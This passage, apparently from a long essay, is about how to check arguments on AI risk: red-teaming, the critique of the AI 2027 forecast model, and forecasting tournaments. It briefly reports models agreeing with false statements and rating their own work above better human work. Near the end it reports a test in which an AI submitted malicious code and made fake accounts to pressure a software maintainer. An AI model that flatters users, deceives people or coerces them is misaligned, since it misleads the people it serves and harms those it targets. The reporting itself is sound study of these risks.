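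Models can also go along with what the user seems to want. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues turned competition problems into false statements and asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Asking a model to confirm an argument is therefore a weaker test than asking it for the most damaging objection. It may also help not to reveal who wrote the argument or which conclusion the author prefers.

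Models seem to be biased towards their own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models rated their own output above better work by people. If this also applies to arguments, a model that helped write an essay is a poor choice to review it, and a model that judges between its own objection and a human author's reply may favour the objection. Using a different company's model is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough, since models trained on similar text could miss the same errors.

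The tests of error finding described here all used scientific papers or mathematics, where people can usually agree on what the error is, so they give little idea of how well a model would find an equivocation in an essay on AI risk. Someone who wants to rely on a model for that could first run a small test with planted errors. They could take several arguments from both sides, make a copy of each with one premise removed or one word used in two senses, and give the model both versions in random order. They could then count how often the model catches the planted errors, and how often it reports errors in the originals, to see whether it finds fault with everything.

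### Why proof checkers don't settle these arguments

In mathematics, a model's mistakes matter less when a proof checker can catch them. Lean, the best-known one, checks every step of a formal proof, so obfuscation can't hide a weak step. Lean would reject the proof about numbers divisible by 3 until the author supplied the missing theorem about primes, even if a mathematician would find that theorem obvious. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended and that the proof adds no unwanted assumptions.

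Someone could also write the toy argument about power-seeking AI in Lean. Its premises are that a system that makes plans has goals, and that a system that has goals will seek power. The writer would have to replace "has goals" with a symbol. If the same symbol appears in both premises, Lean will accept the step from making plans to seeking power. This moves the problem from the logic to the premises, at least one of which may be false of real systems, and Lean can't check whether they are true.

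A more careful writer would use one symbol for having a goal in the thin sense, as a route planner does, and another for having a lasting aim. Lean would then reject the step until the writer added a premise connecting the two. This usefully exposes the hidden premise, but only if the writer has already noticed the two senses.

Lean could also confirm that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, but not that 40% is the right probability for the fifth premise. Most disagreement about AI risk is over probabilities like that one.

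Language models can translate ordinary text into Lean, but a person has to compare the translation with the original, as with the probability diagrams that AMTAIR produces. This is usually manageable for a theorem about prime numbers, because "prime" has an exact definition. Because "seeks power" has no such definition, two careful translators could turn the same essay into different formal arguments, and Lean might accept one and reject the other.

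## Red-teaming, and the errors found in the AI 2027 forecast

Testing a premise about future AI systems means looking for reasons it might be false, which people seldom do for a view they already hold. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for faults in a piece of work. An author can do some of it alone, a colleague can play the critic, or an organisation can pay outsiders to do it.

### Considering the opposite

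In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students two studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. Students tended to rate the study that agreed with them as better research, and they became more convinced of their original view. Telling students to be objective and unbiased didn't help. The bias disappeared among students who asked themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

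Readers can ask the same question about AI risk. Someone impressed by an artificial test in which a model deceived its users could ask whether an equally artificial test in which the model stayed honest would have reassured them.

The technique also works on some expert judgements. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the higher price valued the car about 1,000 marks higher on average. When the researchers first asked the experts what might be wrong with the price, the gap shrank to about 350 marks.

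Other results concern only confidence. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions, and some then wrote a reason why their answer might be wrong. This made them less overconfident, while writing a reason in favour had no effect. They had already chosen their answers, so the exercise couldn't improve accuracy.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig did find a small gain in accuracy. They asked people to guess the dates of historical events, then assume the guess was wrong, think about why, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was about 4% more accurate than the first guess. Averaging produced almost no gain for people who simply guessed twice.

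Asking for too many objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways things could have gone differently saw the outcome as more inevitable than people who listed two. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. Asking for two or three serious objections is probably better than asking for a long list.

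### Devil's advocates and premortems

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the group's view. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority. They tested three versions of the role, which differed in whether the group knew the advocate's own opinion and what it was. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. In related work by the same team, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

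An assigned critic still seems better than none. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with only an expert's recommendation.

Unlike Nemeth's experiment, a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether groups reached the right answer. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, and a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did better even if nobody favoured the best candidate, and better still if someone did. A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right. An organisation that wants its case for or against AI risk tested should look for someone who really doubts it.

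In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member writes down why. Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested it on 178 people who had read a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or writing an ordinary critique. The study didn't measure whether the plan was good, so it doesn't show that the lower confidence was more accurate.

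Klein has also written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He was citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. Their experiments counted and classified the reasons people gave but couldn't check whether the reasons were correct, so they don't support his claim about accuracy. People gave more reasons when they treated the event as certain, but it mattered little whether they placed it in the past or the future.

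In a premortem on an AI forecast, someone who expects a catastrophe could imagine that it is 2045 and nothing terrible has happened, while someone who expects no catastrophe could imagine that one happened in 2031.

### Prizes for criticism

Organisations worried about AI have tried paying for sincere disagreement. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its probabilities for AI risk. The fund closed when FTX collapsed two months later. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran its own contest, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered, and divided $225,000 among six other essays.

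Most of the winners argued for less worry or longer timelines. Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, attacked an analogy with evolution. Some people argue that human abilities grew explosively after a long period of slow evolution, and that AI abilities may similarly leap ahead of our efforts to control them. Pope replied that the human leap happened because people began to pass on what they had learned, most of which had previously died with each individual. He argued that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. If he is right, the analogy doesn't support a leap in AI abilities, and people who expect one need another argument for it.

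Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who wrote another winning entry, pointed out that people have little reason to save if they expect enormous wealth or extinction soon. Such expectations should raise real interest rates, but those rates were low. The argument assumes that investors have thought about AI and would act on their conclusions.

A third winning essay shows that criticism needs checking too. Alex Bates assigned ranges of probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises and calculated a risk of about 1.6%, much lower than the usual estimates. Readers objected that this figure was a geometric mean. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 20% risk or one with a 0.1% risk. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the two risks is 1.4%. Bates was right that most of the risk could come from a minority of possible worlds, but that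 doesn't make the overall risk small.

These contests mostly produced new arguments, not line-by-line checks of old ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) promised thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios, and the team also paid people who found errors in its work. The search for errors went better than the search for scenarios. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenarios "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped".

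### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a leading AI company automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people slow down in time. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

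One of the scenario's five research supplements forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had chosen most of the numbers in it. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this supplement.

The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on tasks and checks which ones AI can do. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. It ended when the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that horizon at 10 years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.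 Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, apart from any speed-up due to AI doing research, and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The second possibility has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

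t = T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives almost the same series, without the 1 at the start but with 0.9ⁿ at the end. Subtracting the new equation from the old one cancels everything in between, which leaves 0.1t = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ), or

t = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take T/0.1, or 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

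The starting ability doesn't appear in that result. The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach tasks that take 10 working years (20,000 hours), excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting with an ability 60 billion times smaller delays the result by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. When a Reddit user set the starting ability to 15 nanoseconds in the AI 2027 team's simulation, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

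titotal accepted that a curve like this could be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted evidence for it, because the 10% matters so much. With 5%, the 10-year mark comes after 51 months, and with 15% it comes after 28. The original simulation treated the 10% as certain.

METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the trend. titotal fitted two curves that matched them about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite task length, and the other had reached a few months.

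In a fuller defence since then, Lifland told AXRP that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. He also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. This is a reasonable argument that doublings will eventually get faster, but it doesn't establish whether the steep rise comes in 2028 or 2050. Lifland agrees that the shape of the curve is very hard to determine.

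### A reversed argument and a mismatched graph

One of the supplement's reasons for expecting faster doublings actually counts against them. AI companies used to wait longer before releasing a model. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after about one month. The supplement cited this shrinking delay as evidence that growth was speeding up.

Suppose one model is finished in January 2023 and released seven months later, and a better one is finished in January 2025 and released one month later. The models were finished 24 months apart but released only 18 months apart, so going by release dates, as METR's chart does, makes progress look a third faster than it was. If the delay shrank mainly in recent years, using release dates also makes progress look as if it has recently accelerated. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

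titotal also found that a graph in *AI 2027* didn't come from the model. The caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling gets easier, while the model used 10%. One data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest models were missing. Two of the authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, later shared versions of the graph with new results added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. Lifland said that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. When he plotted actual runs of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

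The supplement's second method, which the authors preferred, had a similar problem. It showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to predict when AI would match the best human. But the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of that curve, and Jurkovic's most likely date was months before the range the curve gave.

titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised, because a table in the supplement did list the chosen dates. The criticism that the text gave the wrong impression survived the correction.

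### What the authors granted

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and promised titotal a $500 bounty. They accepted that the graph was misleading and that the argument about release delays should be removed. They also accepted that the RE-Bench dates fitted badly with the rest of the model, and that they should have said more clearly that even the "exponential" version speeds up once AI helps with research.

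They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. A version of the model Lifland had updated shortly before the critique appeared still gave this a probability of roughly 25% to 40%. Someone who was very confident that doublings wouldn't get faster on their own, but accepted the rest of the model, would still get more than 10%. They also argued that forecasters have to estimate important factors by judgement when there are no data, and that their model was the least bad one available.

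The last point is a weak defence of the numbers because, as a reader replied, the best available model can still be too poor to distinguish 2027 from 2035. The critique by titotal showed that the model gave much less support for superhuman coders by 2027 than readers might have thought, but it didn't show that they were unlikely by then.

Lifland at first expected the critique to make little difference to his overall forecast, then added that it might make some. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that in July 2025 he moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

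### The rebuilt model

The team published a new model in December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), using Lifland's middle estimates throughout, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old version in which doublings get shorter to December 2031 in the new model. Of the five years' difference, about one year came from new estimates of time horizons and similar quantities, another from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and a third year from counting the computing power that experiments need.

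The other two years came from how the model treated AI's help with research before full automation. The old model contained an unintended assumption that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research during that period.

titotal had criticised this part of the model too. Running the simulation backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up research on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. In their reply, the authors wrote that they hadn't had a chance to look into this section closely and that the speed-up seemed reasonable intuitively. They gave most of their attention to the shape of the curve, but the part they left for later turned out to matter more. Meanwhile, the idea that doublings get faster survived, and Lifland raised his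 probability for it from 45% to 90%.

### How the forecasts have compared with events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. That figure weights each category of prediction equally, and weighting each prediction equally instead gives 75% or more. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on a test of programming skill by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

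The mismatched graph also affected the grading. METR's time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. Someone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought it was far off on this measure, when the model's prediction was close.

The authors' medians for AGI moved later and then earlier again.

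| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the last change mainly to faster progress in programming than the team had expected. By the summer, the team thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

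In November 2026 they changed their minds much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. If METR's estimate is right, the rebuilt model's forecast was too slow.

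Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The update depends heavily on METR's estimate, and much of the surprise disappears at the bottom of that estimate's range.

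Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but doubts what the team infers from them. Faster AI research at one company doesn't show that AI will soon match experts in other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. The step from automated research to superintelligence depends on the hidden premise that progress will carry over to those fields, and METR's report provides no evidence for it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

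*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by the scenario are more than 100 times longer than those the companies report for their own research work. This gap is compatible with the February grading, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research, but it is evidence that a long time horizon on those tasks doesn't show an AI can do a researcher's job. The size of the gap depends on whether the comparison uses the forecast model's runs or the steeper published graph.

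Most other forecasters have predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that several other people, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, shortened their timelines in November. They were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

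### Hundreds of readers and one who rebuilt the model

Nobody has published the comments of the hundreds of reviewers, who may have caught many errors before publication. The errors that remained were hard to see by reading. The supplement contained almost no equations, so titotal had to turn the sentence about doublings into a formula. titotal also had to extend the curve past the dates in the forecast, run the simulation backwards, and compare the text with the code. This took skill at modelling but little expertise in AI, and titotal doesn't claim to be an AI expert.

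Suppose each of 200 light readers has a 0.1% chance of noticing a fault like the infinite curve. If their chances are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them will notice it. The real figure is probably lower, because light readers tend to miss the same errors. One person who rebuilds the model might have a 50% chance of noticing the fault.

This is only one case, and it is well known because the critic found something. titotal also wasn't the only critic, since a reader, Peter Johnson, had already pointed out problems, and Lifland found his feedback useful. But the case suggests that an author with money for reviews should pay a few people to reconstruct the argument's most important step before asking hundreds to read the whole text, because review by hundreds of people is weak evidence that anyone has checked that step.

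### Why a faulty model need not mean a wrong forecast

Errors in the timeline model don't show that its conclusion is false, and the 2027 date didn't come from the model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and the team began drafting the scenario in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that moving the scenario by a year would have taken a lot of work, and that the timeline forecast mainly explained their reasoning. Faults in the forecast therefore do little to weaken Kokotajlo's original reason for expecting AGI soon. For the same reason, readers shouldn't have counted the model as much independent support for his view.

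Early versions of the model helped move Lifland's median from 2035 to 2032, so he had good reason to move it later again when the errors were found.

Errors can also offset each other or stop mattering as events change. The 2025 model's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research was too high, and the corrected model's estimate seems to have been too low by late 2026. If AI does automate AI research in 2027, the scenario's date will have been about right, which would reflect well on Kokotajlo's judgement but wouldn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

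## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

titotal and the authors of *AI 2027* argued in public posts, and each side chose which points to answer. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what its results would mean.

### How two psychologists tested their dispute

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked one group how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers. Hertwig thought some participants had read "and" as adding two sets of people together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

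They asked Barbara Mellers to arbitrate and collect the data, and the three published the results in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (2001). Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as meaning all bank tellers plus all feminists. He predicted that the effect would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

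In the first experiment, each student estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit one description, and how many were high school teachers. Kahneman's prediction held. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the question about teachers, and the effect disappeared when the description used "and are" but not when it used "and". Kahneman then added five other categories and had people rank them all first, and the effect came back.

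| Experiment | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Nobody had expected this pattern. Kahneman concluded that the ambiguity of "and" was not the cause, and that people read a description more analytically when they see it alone. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are". An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the categories. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance.

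The paper recommends eight rules, some of which the three wished they had followed themselves. The two sides should write down which results would change their minds and how they would interpret unwelcome ones. They should expect the first study to be inconclusive and allow each side a follow-up. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the method wasn't new, because Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two disputants, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

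People who try adversarial collaboration rarely give up their position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 researchers from 13 projects. About 34% said that their beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent. The survey reached only people who had finished or nearly finished, so it excludes collaborations that collapsed. But the method can expose a hidden error. One participant's team discovered that its choice of analysis partly explained why its results contradicted an existing model.

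### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on several global risks, and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

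Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

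The experts were closer on the Olympiad question, which is some reason to prefer their dates for powerful AI. This result is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect powerful AI soon and still expect people to control it.

### Eight weeks of discussion

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two groups hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find them.

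The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answer, known by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the risk.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, so this small convergence was partly a response to current events.

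The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless wouldn't count, although Carlsmith would count it. A broader definition might have produced higher estimates but probably wouldn't have removed the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group.

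### Scoring a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these numbers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can find effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

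| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's chances of a yes. Blake's 15% means odds of 0.176 to 1, and Yael's 31.5% means odds of 0.460 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285 to 1, which is a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

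0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is one point less than the present gap, a reduction of 4.6%.

The published figure is 5.35%, because the study measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. It added up how much each person would expect to gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other was right. For two forecasts p and q, this comes to

(p − q) × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))]

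For Blake and Yael, the result is 1.135 now, 1.603 after a yes and 0.923 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 1.074, about 5.3% below the current value. Rosenberg and colleagues also give an expected gap of 21.48 points, which is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%. This mixes the two scales, but the error makes little difference.

Resolving a crux can widen a disagreement even if it is expected to narrow it on average. If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will be nearly eight points further apart. The gap is expected to narrow on average because METR is more likely not to find them, in which case Yael will worry less.

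The expected change in the gap also depends on the true chance of a yes. If 31.5% is right, the expected gap in percentage points hardly changes, because Yael's two possible forecasts then average to 22.9%. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap shrinks by about 8%. In general, two people who agree on the chance of a yes can't expect the answer to bring them closer in percentage points, unless it might reverse which of them is more worried.

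A low score for a crux is partly unavoidable when someone is very confident. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptic could still change their mind a great deal after an event they thought very unlikely.

### What would change each group's mind

The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, that group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

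Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would signal surprising new evidence. That is sensible, but a crux of this kind doesn't identify the evidence or the step in the argument it would affect.

Some large disagreements weren't cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But in both groups, learning the answer would not change the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

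### Four possible causes of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups had failed to engage with or understand each other, and found moderate evidence against this. In a survey afterwards, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and these lists closely resembled the other side's own. For example, both lists of the sceptics' arguments included the point that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. However, the sceptics' summary of the concerned participants' case left out their argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Summarising an argument is also easier than finding a false step in it, and three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as debating partners.

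Different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. According to the researchers' scores, any single question accounted for about 5% to 10% of it. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, and someone else may find a better question.

There was substantial evidence that the groups differed about the longer term. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The medians for each period were:

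| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected AI to take a long time to master the remaining tasks, and thought it would need far better robots to gain power over the physical world. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, and how well society would respond.

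The last possible cause was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute found was often connected to the disagreements. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. So here too, the two groups disagreed about which past cases AI resembles.

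The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. This finding comes from what participants wrote and said, not from a test of how they judged particular arguments. The institute would like to find out whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts. Until that is known, we can't tell from this difference which group is making a mistake.

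### Why the groups barely converged

Neither group persuaded the other that its case contained a decisive error, but this is only weak evidence that neither case contains one. Participants mainly made forecasts and looked for cruxes, which doesn't require writing out the other side's premises and checking each step. No one planted errors in the arguments to see how many the participants would find. A format could help people discover what they disagree about without being good at finding hidden premises.

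People with different starting assumptions can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the concerned person to about 77%. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their probabilities has roughly tripled.

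Rosenberg and colleagues add that motives other than accuracy may have played a part. The study can't separate these explanations, and they could all be true. Differences in starting assumptions have the most direct support, because the groups described these differences and made forecasts for later centuries that fit them. It is not known how well the format finds errors.

An adversarial collaboration on AI risk might work better with a narrower question. Hertwig and Kahneman argued about the effect of a few words, and they could run another experiment when they didn't like the result. The participants in the AI study had two months to consider the whole case for catastrophe. A collaboration on Carlsmith's fifth premise alone, where his estimate is eight times the superforecasters', could examine how societies have recovered control after large failures. It wouldn't settle the overall risk,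 but one side might find that a particular step in the argument is wrong.

### The 2030 questions in late 2026

No public finding seems to meet all three parts of the METR question yet, but AI systems have come closer to some of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. That skill could help a system acquire resources. But the network had no active defenders, and breaking into it doesn't show that a model could keep itself running in the real world.

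Even if the evidence improves, the wording could lead two people to give the same forecast while imagining very different events. One sceptic, whom the researchers call James, noted that the answer to whether a model has the three abilities might be "Yes, but only barely". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one criterion was much harder than the rest for leading models, because they need specialised hardware and servers.

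Another question concerned a significant example of power-seeking, including the ability to keep up a deception of human experts. In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Some people would count this as the start of such behavior, and others would say the deception was neither sustained nor aimed at gaining power.

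The question of whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems looks settled, since AI has now solved several famous open problems. The sceptics' median forecast was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%, so both groups were too cautious, the concerned group more so. But neither group had expected this outcome to change its estimate of the risk much, so the result does little to settle their main dispute.

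The other strong cruxes remain open. The United States, China, Russia and the European Union have not declared war on one another, and there is no widely accepted solution to the alignment problem. The concerned group's best question involves five alignment researchers. One of them, Paul Christiano, shortened his timelines in November 2026, which makes him less likely to halve his estimate of the risk soon.

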